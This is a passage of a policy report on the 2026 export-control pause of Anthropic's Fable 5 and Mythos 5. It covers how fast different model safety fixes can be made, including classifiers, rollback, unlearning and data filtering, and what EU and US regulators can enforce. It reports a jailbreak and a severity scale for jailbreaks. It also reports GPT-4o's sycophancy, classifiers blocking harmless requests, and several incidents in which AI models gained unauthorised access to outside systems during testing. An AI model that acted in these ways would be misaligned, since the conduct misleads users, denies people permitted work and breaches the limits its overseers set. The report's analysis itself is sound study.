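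Anthropic considered the behaviour in Amazon's report a borderline case, inside the safety margin, but still trained a new classifier to stop it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it does, users get a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers the request instead.

The figure covers one known technique, and an attacker who knows that a method no longer works will look for another. It does not measure Fable 5's general resistance to jailbreaks, and Anthropic did not publish how many attempts it tested or how much it varied them.

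Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag ordinary programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which the classifiers should leave alone. The company did not say how much more often.

Anthropic could act this quickly because a classifier runs alongside a model without changing it. It had also doubled the staff working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch, so it started with a large team that knew the system. The order still seems to have made a difference. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that when his safety organisation, FAR.AI, reports a weakness, developers normally listen but dispute how serious it is, set their own timetable and don't promise to act. Anthropic also disputed the seriousness of this weakness, but it had a repair ready within 18 days.

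### CAISI's check

To check the repair, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reported that the researchers "agree that [the safeguards] are extraordinarily strong".

That sentence is the only public account of the result, and it comes from the company under examination. Shortly before the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety. Outsiders therefore don't know what CAISI tried, how often the safeguards failed or what failure rate it would have accepted. If CAISI's praise also covered the old safeguards, as Anthropic's wording suggests, it is hard to see why Anthropic had to take the model offline to improve them.

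Even so, CAISI's check went further than many in this field. Its staff tested the safeguards directly, whereas the CNIL closed its order against Orange on the company's own evidence. CAISI had done similar work before, when it and its British counterpart tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, as Anthropic has described.

### The return of Mythos 5

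Mythos 5 came back four days before the controls ended. The new classifier, which Anthropic built for Fable 5, seems to have had little to do with its return. Lutnick relied instead on a list of trusted partners. He wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The partners and their foreign employees could use the model, as could Anthropic's foreign staff.

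Mythos 5 probably had fewer users after the pause than before the order. The approved users were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other American and international partners. The pause changed who could use Mythos 5 but did not change the model's behaviour.

### New measures, old practice and promises

When Anthropic announced the repair, it also made commitments to the government, which it acknowledged included both existing work and new proposals. It had been working with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the 2 June executive order, which called for a voluntary scheme to test frontier models before release. It had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years. The table places each item on the five-level scale, from disclosure (1) to structural change (5).

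| Item | Level | New in June? | State on 1 July | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for the reported technique | 4: technical system | Yes | Working | Anthropic revised its safeguards in September |
| More blocks on harmless requests | 3: access limit, as a side effect | Yes | In effect | Fewer blocks from September |
| CAISI's test of the safeguards | 4: process | The test was new, the practice was not | Finished | Results not public |
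| Approved list for Mythos 5 | 3: access limit | Yes | In effect | Mythos 5.1 also for vetted partners only |
| Early government access to new models and safeguards | 4: process | Extends existing practice | Promise | Government framework finished in August but secret |
| Fast warnings to government about jailbreaks and misuse | 4: process | Partly | Promise | Outsiders can't check it |
| Severity scale for jailbreaks | 1: disclosure | Yes | Outline | Published as an early draft |
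| Channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks | 4: process | A new channel, but bug bounties existed | Launched | Open to researchers |
| Round-the-clock team watching for reports | 4: process | Yes | Promise | Unclear |
| Staff and computing power for joint research | 4: process | Extends existing work | Promise | Unclear |

Nothing reached the fifth level. The classifier is the only new technical fix, and the other items at level 4 are procedures for dealing with officials and researchers.

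The reporting channel is an example of a new measure that builds on an old one. Anthropic set up a programme on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws, for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. By the launch, Anthropic had already run a public bounty programme, which drew about 100,000 attempts, and a private one, which drew 2,000 submissions, according to SC Media. Neither produced a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Amazon's narrower finding reached the government within three days of the release, so a permanent channel is a sensible addition.

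### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way of measuring how serious a jailbreak was. The company therefore began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The resulting Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each step is several times more serious than the one below. Testers score a jailbreak on four questions:

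- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- On how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

The sum gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives an attacker no more capability than existing tools do, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

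Anthropic illustrates the effect with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have counted as far more serious than the same jailbreak today, which would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Based on Anthropic's own findings, Amazon's jailbreak would probably also score CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything it unlocked. A government using the scale would then have had little reason to act on 12 June. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result when it drew up the scale, which is a reason for others to examine the scoring closely. Scoring a jailbreak against what other models can do is still defensible, because taking one model offline protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But as ordinary models improve, a jailbreak that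 gives a criminal real help may score lower every year, and each developer can point to the others as a reason not to repair it.

A severity scale is most useful to a regulator if each level has a remediation deadline. In June Anthropic promised an immediate response only to the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues for a shared scale by comparing jailbreaks to ordinary software flaws, which the security industry took two decades to learn to grade. Anthropic published the details of its own scale after Fable 5 returned and called it an early draft.

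### What became of the promises

The most visible change after July was that Anthropic partly relaxed its strict safeguards. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, while medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer. Anthropic had not said how many more requests the June classifier would block, so it is hard to tell whether programmers were better or worse off than on 9 June.

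Anthropic presented this as an improvement, and it may well be one. It had told Axios in June that it was starting cautiously and would refine the safeguards over time. But it was also under commercial pressure. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. The government's pressure for strict safeguards eased when the controls ended, while customers kept complaining. A regulator that accepts a repair like this one needs to retest it later, and it is unclear whether CAISI did.

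The promise of early access depends on the government's own plans. Under the June executive order, developers could give officials access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but kept it secret, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The exact terms of Anthropic's commitments are also secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept them. Lutnick's letter of 30 June gave only headings: detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for releases, and reporting malicious activity.

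Over the summer, other faults came to light that the June repair could not have fixed. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in one of its own tests. In both cases the testers had deliberately run the models without cybersecurity safeguards, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, so a classifier that blocks users' dangerous requests could not have prevented the incidents.

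### An order without conditions

Lutnick did not publish the order or explain in it how Anthropic could get the restrictions lifted. On 12 June the government had given the company only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. According to Fortune, officials later told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. This was much less specific than the itemised list of deficiencies that American banks received about their living wills.

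Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for his evidence, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether officials had first invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and whether other models on sale had the same abilities.

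Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau at Commerce, gave a fuller reply in July. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He said no other department had formally reviewed the order because "is informed" letters don't require the approvals that ordinary licence applications do. Urgency is a reasonable ground for skipping that review on the first day, but it doesn't explain why the government held none in the next two weeks.

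Some critics doubted that the jailbreak was the real reason. In February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, amid a dispute over limits on military uses of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the administration was using the law to hurt a company it disliked. The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence against this. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and officials reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July. But Anthropic received an order, not a request, and only after it had launched. The Center for American Progress, a severe critic, accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Commerce could do most to settle the matter by publishing its assessment.

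### Licensing in practice

The executive order of 2 June expressly disclaims mandatory licensing of AI models, but critics from different political camps think the government has created it anyway. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the voluntary scheme as a preapproval system in all but name. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it "almost vibes-based" in remarks that PYMNTS carried. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, called the result a de facto licensing system. Its rules were still secret, so Conner could not say which models it covered, who had seen the framework, or whether developers could still share models with foreign governments.

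Kessler nearly confirmed the description. When asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary route.

The government can still use those tools against Anthropic. In the letter that ended the controls, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal, as Spencer Fane pointed out. Anthropic's share-sale prospectus lists government action among the risks to its revenue and reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent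 and fair process.

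## How long does each kind of safety change to a model take?

Anthropic trained its June classifier in at most 18 days, partly because it did not have to change the model. A chatbot has several layers, and the time a repair takes depends mostly on which layer it changes. The deepest is pretraining, in which a developer trains a model on a vast amount of text. The developer then trains the model further to behave like an assistant. When someone uses the chatbot, a system prompt (written instructions the model receives before each conversation) steers it, classifiers screen requests and answers, and the app controls which features people can use. Developers can change the outer layers within hours, but changing pretraining means building a new model.

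### Switching a feature off

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people in early February 2024. Users soon complained that its historical images were inaccurate, and Google switched the feature off on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google's Gemini AI image generation plans to return 'in a few weeks'* (2024). The next day, Raghavan (2024) explained the fault in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as "football players", but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

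Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said days later that he hoped to have the feature back in "the next couple of weeks, few weeks", RTÉ reported. It took just over six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the return to 28 August, initially for paying subscribers who wrote in English. The feature returned with a new image model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* also mentions better test sets and exercises in which testers tried to make the model misbehave. Gemini still would not depict children or make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

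The repair probably didn't need the full six months, since no regulator had set Google a deadline and the rest of Gemini kept working. But Hassabis presumably knew the product well, and his estimate was still off by several months.

Switching a feature off doesn't fix the fault, and it works only if the risky ability is a separate feature, as image generation is. It doesn't work for finding software flaws, because a model uses much the same skill to repair a program as to attack it.

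### Going back to an earlier version

A developer that has kept the previous version of a model can send users back to it. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, after an update made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

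- On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, OpenAI released the update.
- Over the weekend it watched how people used the model, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong.
- Late on Sunday night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm.
- On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI took about two days to remove the fault after recognising it. The drawbacks were modest, though users presumably also lost the update's other changes, including work on memory and fresher data.

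Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version lacked the fault or had it to a lesser degree. GPT-4o's predecessor, for example, showed less of the unwanted behavior that GPT-4o had developed. If the problem is a dangerous ability that first appears in a new model, rolling back means withdrawing that model. A developer that has published a model's weights for download can't roll back at all, because it doesn't control the copies.

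### Rewriting the system prompt

The system prompt is ordinary text, so a developer can edit it in minutes. xAI makes Grok's prompts public, and in February 2025 users noticed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

A bad instruction takes effect just as fast. In July 2025, an update accidentally gave Grok's account on X outdated instructions, and the chatbot soon called itself "MechaHitler". The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI then removed the old code and published the new prompt.

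Even a harmless-looking line in a prompt can have side effects. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a length limit to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make it less wordy. InfoQ (2026) reported that weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Every change to the prompt must now pass a broad set of tests for each model, according to The Decoder. The tests should catch more mistakes, but they will also add time to each edit.

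A system prompt works well for setting a model's tone and manners, but it is weak protection against people seeking dangerous help, because it doesn't remove the model's knowledge and users can look for wording that gets around the instructions.

### Retuning a classifier

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology, because it feared that the model could help somebody develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise safeguard would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, describes how the company narrowed the block over "several weeks":

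1. Staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, and spelled out harmless uses in detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules.
3. Anthropic made new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the classifier still generally blocked harmful requests and research that could serve either good or bad ends.

In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 5 fell by about 85%. People can now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for drug development.

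Anthropic had a crude block ready on launch day and a more precise one two months later. A developer can make a classifier stricter almost at once by lowering its blocking threshold, but then needs weeks to stop it from blocking the wrong people. A company with a deadline of a few days will therefore tend to deliver the crude version.

An example with invented numbers shows why precision matters. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests but mistakenly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 5,000 a day. If a stricter setting raises the catch rate to 99% and the false positive rate to 2%, the classifier stops nine more harmful requests a day but blocks about 20,000 harmless ones. That is 15,000 more than before, or roughly 1,700 for each additional harmful request stopped.

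Whether the stricter setting is worthwhile depends on the harm. It might be for help with a pathogen, but probably isn't for a clumsy phishing email. The number of blocked requests is also a poor guide to the number of attackers, since in this example the stricter setting blocks about 200 harmless requests for every harmful one.

Some newer classifiers don't need retraining when the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that reads the developer's written policy each time it judges a message. Teams can update the policy quickly by editing its text, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains. This could remove the retraining step from Anthropic's list, but the drafting, consultation and checks would remain. Reasoning through a policy for every message also probably costs more than running a small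 fixed classifier.

Classifiers protect a model only while the developer runs them, and anyone who downloads the model's weights can run it without them. Their effectiveness on the developer's own servers is disputed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) write that even these defences fail against jailbreaks that take little effort to find. Anthropic maintains that its classifiers make jailbreaking Fable 5 take substantial resources and effort. Amazon's finding is evidence against that, though it was narrow.

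### Training the finished model further

To change how a model behaves in general, a developer has to train it further. In its account of the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI says it first trains the pretrained model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or by other models. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users.

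The signals interact, and this made GPT-4o more sycophantic. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A company ordered to train away one fault could introduce another in the same way.

Checking a change takes up a good part of the time. Before releasing one update, OpenAI ran standard tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, tested its safety, and tried it on a small number of users, who liked it. Some staff felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the launch checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called "the wrong call".

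OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. That was the company's ordinary pace, and it would surely move faster if its product were offline. Some developers also train for safety separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one copy of the model at large scale for ability and another on safety data, then training a final model to imitate both. The developers could in principle retrain only the safety copy, but they would have to repeat that last training step and the tests.

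### Removing what a model already knows

Further training changes what a model tends to say much more reliably than what it knows. Machine unlearning aims to delete chosen knowledge from a finished model without harming the rest. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that most methods do this by training the model on the material it should forget, and studies have repeatedly found the results fragile. Rathi and Radford conclude that once a capability exists in a pretrained model, it is "extremely hard" to remove.

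The usual test of fragility is to train the model again briefly and see whether the knowledge returns. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of such training, or fewer, consistently undo existing methods. One of the strongest, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing when it meets dangerous material. In the paper's tests, even further training on harmless encyclopedia text quickly made it stop working.

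This matters less if only the developer can train the model. When O'Brien and colleagues questioned their models without training them further, circuit breaking hid dangerous knowledge about as well as keeping it out of the training data. A regulator could reasonably accept suppression for a model that stays on a company's servers, as long as the weights aren't stolen and customers can't retrain it.

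Even then, it is hard to prove that the information has been removed. Chatbots increasingly use search, stored memories and other tools, which may return a fact the model has forgotten. A 2026 review by Xu, Du and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found that tests of the model alone can't establish that information is gone from these outside stores, or that it will stay gone after later updates.

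### Filtering the data before training

The alternative is to keep dangerous material out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that could help with weapons, using a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. A keyword list cleared about 92% of the documents, and a small classifier examined the rest. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

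The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) from scratch. The filtered models did no better than chance on one set of questions about the stand-in knowledge, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also withstood 10,000 steps of training on the forbidden subject, more than ten times as many as the methods applied to finished models could withstand.

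Filtering training data works best for removing factual knowledge. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody pastes into the conversation or that it finds through search, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried resisted an attacker who combined such information with retraining. Filtering is also a poor remedy for bad behaviour, and it wouldn't have fixed GPT-4o's flattery. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it, perhaps because a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it.

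Rathi and Radford later made the method more precise by removing single tokens instead of whole documents. A dangerous sentence can appear in an otherwise useful article, so removing only tokens preserves more harmless knowledge. They tested this by removing medicine, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while trying to keep biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, learned as little medicine as an ordinary model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although frontier models are far larger than any in the experiment.

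However, this protection can be removed at low cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Filtering made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most $79 of computing time, even for the largest model. They estimate that an attacker with suitable data could also undo the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' models for less than $100.

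The main obstacle may be the data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harmless stand-in material and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. The attackers in Maiwald and colleagues' study avoided this problem because they already had the sequences that the filter had removed.

For a regulator, the main drawback of data filtering is the time it takes. The filtering itself takes days, but the developer must then pretrain a new model. Developers seldom publish how long this takes for a frontier model. It is probably a few months, followed by further training and safety tests. A company is unlikely to start such a run to satisfy a 60-day order, though it could promise to filter the data for its next model.

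Most leading laboratories already do some filtering, but outsiders know little about it. In August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, is a little more specific. Its developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details, and left filters for individual harms to future work. Developers must also judge how much to remove. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic scored every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold, and moving the threshold traded safety against usefulness.

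A newer technique could make this slow change quick. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models with separate compartments for hazardous subjects. Training on virology, for example, changes only the virology compartment, which the developer can later delete or keep for vetted users. One training run with four compartments produced a model with 16 possible configurations. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a compartment worked about as well as filtering.

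Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the technique in any Claude model and may never do so. Cybersecurity was one of the four subjects tested, but the experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could still debug a program. Some hazardous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them. A developer has to build the compartments before training starts, so the technique cannot fix a model that is already on sale.

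### Changing tests, security and staff

Editing a model does not fix faults in how a company finds problems. Programmers began complaining about Claude Code in early March 2026. Anthropic traced the trouble to three separate changes, including a length limit, and reversed the last of them on 20 April. It says the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. Finding the causes took weeks, although reversing the length limit was trivial. A deadline that starts when the regulator reports a symptom may run out before the company knows the cause.

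A company can quickly reassign its own staff to safety work, but extra people shorten the work only up to a point. Before the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic reinforced its cybersecurity safeguards team with people from its other teams. At launch, it wrote that it had been improving the safeguards for "the past few months" and that they were still stricter than would be ideal.

Showing that a new test works takes longer than writing it. Within a week of the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its launch checks, but outsiders could judge the result only over later releases. The time needed to secure model weights against theft is even harder to estimate, because laboratories publish little about it. A rough guide comes from banking, where DBS needed up to 24 months for the structural part of its technology repair, under its regulator's supervision.

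### Where AI assistance saves time

AI now does part of the preparatory work for these repairs. O'Brien and colleagues used one language model to draw up their keyword list and another to write test questions. Rathi and Radford used Claude to clean their test data and grade answers, and trained classifiers that need little compute without labelling large amounts of text by hand. These jobs would once have taken specialists weeks or months. AI plausibly saved time, but neither team timed the work with and without it.

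O'Brien and colleagues also asked Claude to rewrite biology papers with false information, hoping that a model trained on them would learn the wrong facts. It didn't work, and the training often improved the model's score on the questions they wanted it to fail.

The best evidence from 2026 is Anthropic's biology update, which took several weeks even though the company has some of the strongest models. Anthropic did not publish how long each step took, but people had to decide which uses to allow, ask experts whether they agreed, and check the result for dangerous gaps. AI probably shortens these steps least. Pretraining also remains slow because it depends on how many chips a company has. Finding faults that appear only in real use remains slow too. For example, OpenAI's tests and small trial both missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

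The times below come from the cases above, except for the length of a frontier pretraining run, which is an estimate.

| Change | Time | How easily outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature switch or access limit | Hours to switch off; over six months before Gemini's pictures of people returned | Easy: anyone with an account can try the feature |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Fairly easy from the model's behaviour, but only the developer can confirm the version |
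| System prompt | Hours, or days with proper testing | Easy if the developer publishes the prompt, otherwise only from its effects |
| Safety classifier | Up to 18 days for one jailbreak; several weeks for the biology rules | Moderate: testers can measure what it blocks, but need an agreed set of requests |
| Further training | About ten weeks between major GPT-4o updates | Moderate for behaviour, hard for hidden knowledge |
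| Removing knowledge from a finished model | No dependable method yet | Hard: testers need to retrain the model to see whether the knowledge returns |
| New pretraining with filtered data | Days to filter, probably months to train | Hard: testers need the training data or the weights |
| Tests, security and staffing | A month to double one team; possibly years for deep changes | Hard without inspectors inside the company |

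## Who can order a frontier model paused or changed today?

Only the developer can make the repairs described above, so a government that wants one has to persuade the company or order it to act. In the European Union and the United States, two authorities can take a frontier model off the market because it is dangerous. The European Commission gained its power in August 2026 and has not publicly used it. The US Commerce Department used export controls in June, under a law Congress wrote for another purpose. Data protection authorities can also halt a chatbot, as Italy did in 2023, but only over its use of personal data. Most other measures in force produce information rather than repairs.

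| Measure | Who holds the power | What it can demand | How fast | Who checks | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 (EU) | European Commission | Compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | No time limit in the law | AI Office or outside experts | Yes |
| Ban on nudification tools (EU) | AI Office and national authorities | An end to the banned uses | Since 2 December 2026 | The same authorities | For that use |
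| Digital Services Act (EU) | European Commission | Assessment and reduction of ChatGPT's risks | Four months, to the end of December | Commission and independent auditors | Perhaps a feature, by urgent order |
| Export controls (US) | Commerce Department | A licence before foreigners get access | About 90 minutes in June | CAISI, in June | Yes, in practice |
| Executive order of June 2026 (US) | Federal government | Nothing; it invites developers to share models | Up to 30 days before release | Government testers | No |
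| White House Accord (US) | Nobody can enforce it | Safety teams, auditors, minimum standards | 31 December and 31 January | Auditors and board committees | No |
| Subpoenas (US) | Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony | Inquiry open since the summer | The commission | No |
| State laws (US) | State officials | Published safety plans and incident reports | 72 hours or 15 days to report | State officials; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | No |

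### Europe's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules through its AI Office. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

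The Commission would normally reach Article 93 in four steps:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline.
2. The Office tests the model or appoints independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows them to ask for access to the model, including its source code.
3. The Office may open a "structured dialogue". If the developer of a model with systemic risk (one of the most capable, with extra legal duties) offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
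4. The Commission asks for measures.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a developer meet its ordinary duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may demand mitigation only after its tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, a recall has no such condition and only has to be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for mitigation, so a cautious Commission will test first.

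The article sets no time limit for any of this. The Commission could presumably set a deadline when it asks for a measure, but nothing obliges it to. It also has little capacity to test. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

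### How the Commission has used it so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

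The Commission's language was tougher than its actions. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, reportedly about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into three outside organisations' systems. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By early December the Commission had announced no request under Article 93.

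Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents. One likely difficulty is that the models got out while their developers were testing them. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's place on the market, so if a developer uses a dangerous model only internally, a recall would not take it away. The Commission might have to evaluate the model and then rely on mitigation instead.

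The Commission would also have to find out about the model. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Even so, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Responsive regulation usually starts with dialogue, which is better suited to missing documentation than to a model that is already breaking into computers.

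### Nudification tools and ChatGPT

The EU's ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate explicit content without the subject's consent, and those that generate child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments were already in the official text in July, so companies had at least four months' notice.

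In January 2026, governments had to argue that Grok's pictures broke laws on platforms, privacy and intimate images. A ban of this kind now lets the Commission start from a prohibited practice. But a photograph still doesn't show whether its subject has agreed, and pictures without nudity, like those Grok made for Reuters, may fall outside a ban on explicit content.

Enforcement could also be uneven. The AI Office shares the work with national authorities, according to a summary of the Commission's announcement by OPI, Greece's copyright organisation. Yicai reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. The deadline was August 2025.

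ChatGPT faces a separate deadline under the EU's Digital Services Act, whose strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August the Commission classed ChatGPT as such a search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Act, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI has four months, until the end of December, to start meeting those duties. It must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to children or to users' mental health.

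The four-month deadline marks the start of a continuing duty, so OpenAI can meet it with a risk assessment and measures that turn out to be weak. The risk reports X published under the same law never mentioned Grok. Still, designation gives the Commission a faster tool than Article 93. The Commission could threaten to suspend a ChatGPT feature at two days' notice, as it did with TikTok Lite's rewards, though probably not the underlying model, which OpenAI also sells to other businesses.

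### What Washington can enforce

The June 2026 executive order sets up only voluntary reviews (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and gives officials no power to delay a release if they dislike what they find.

The White House Accord of 29 September is voluntary too. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed these:

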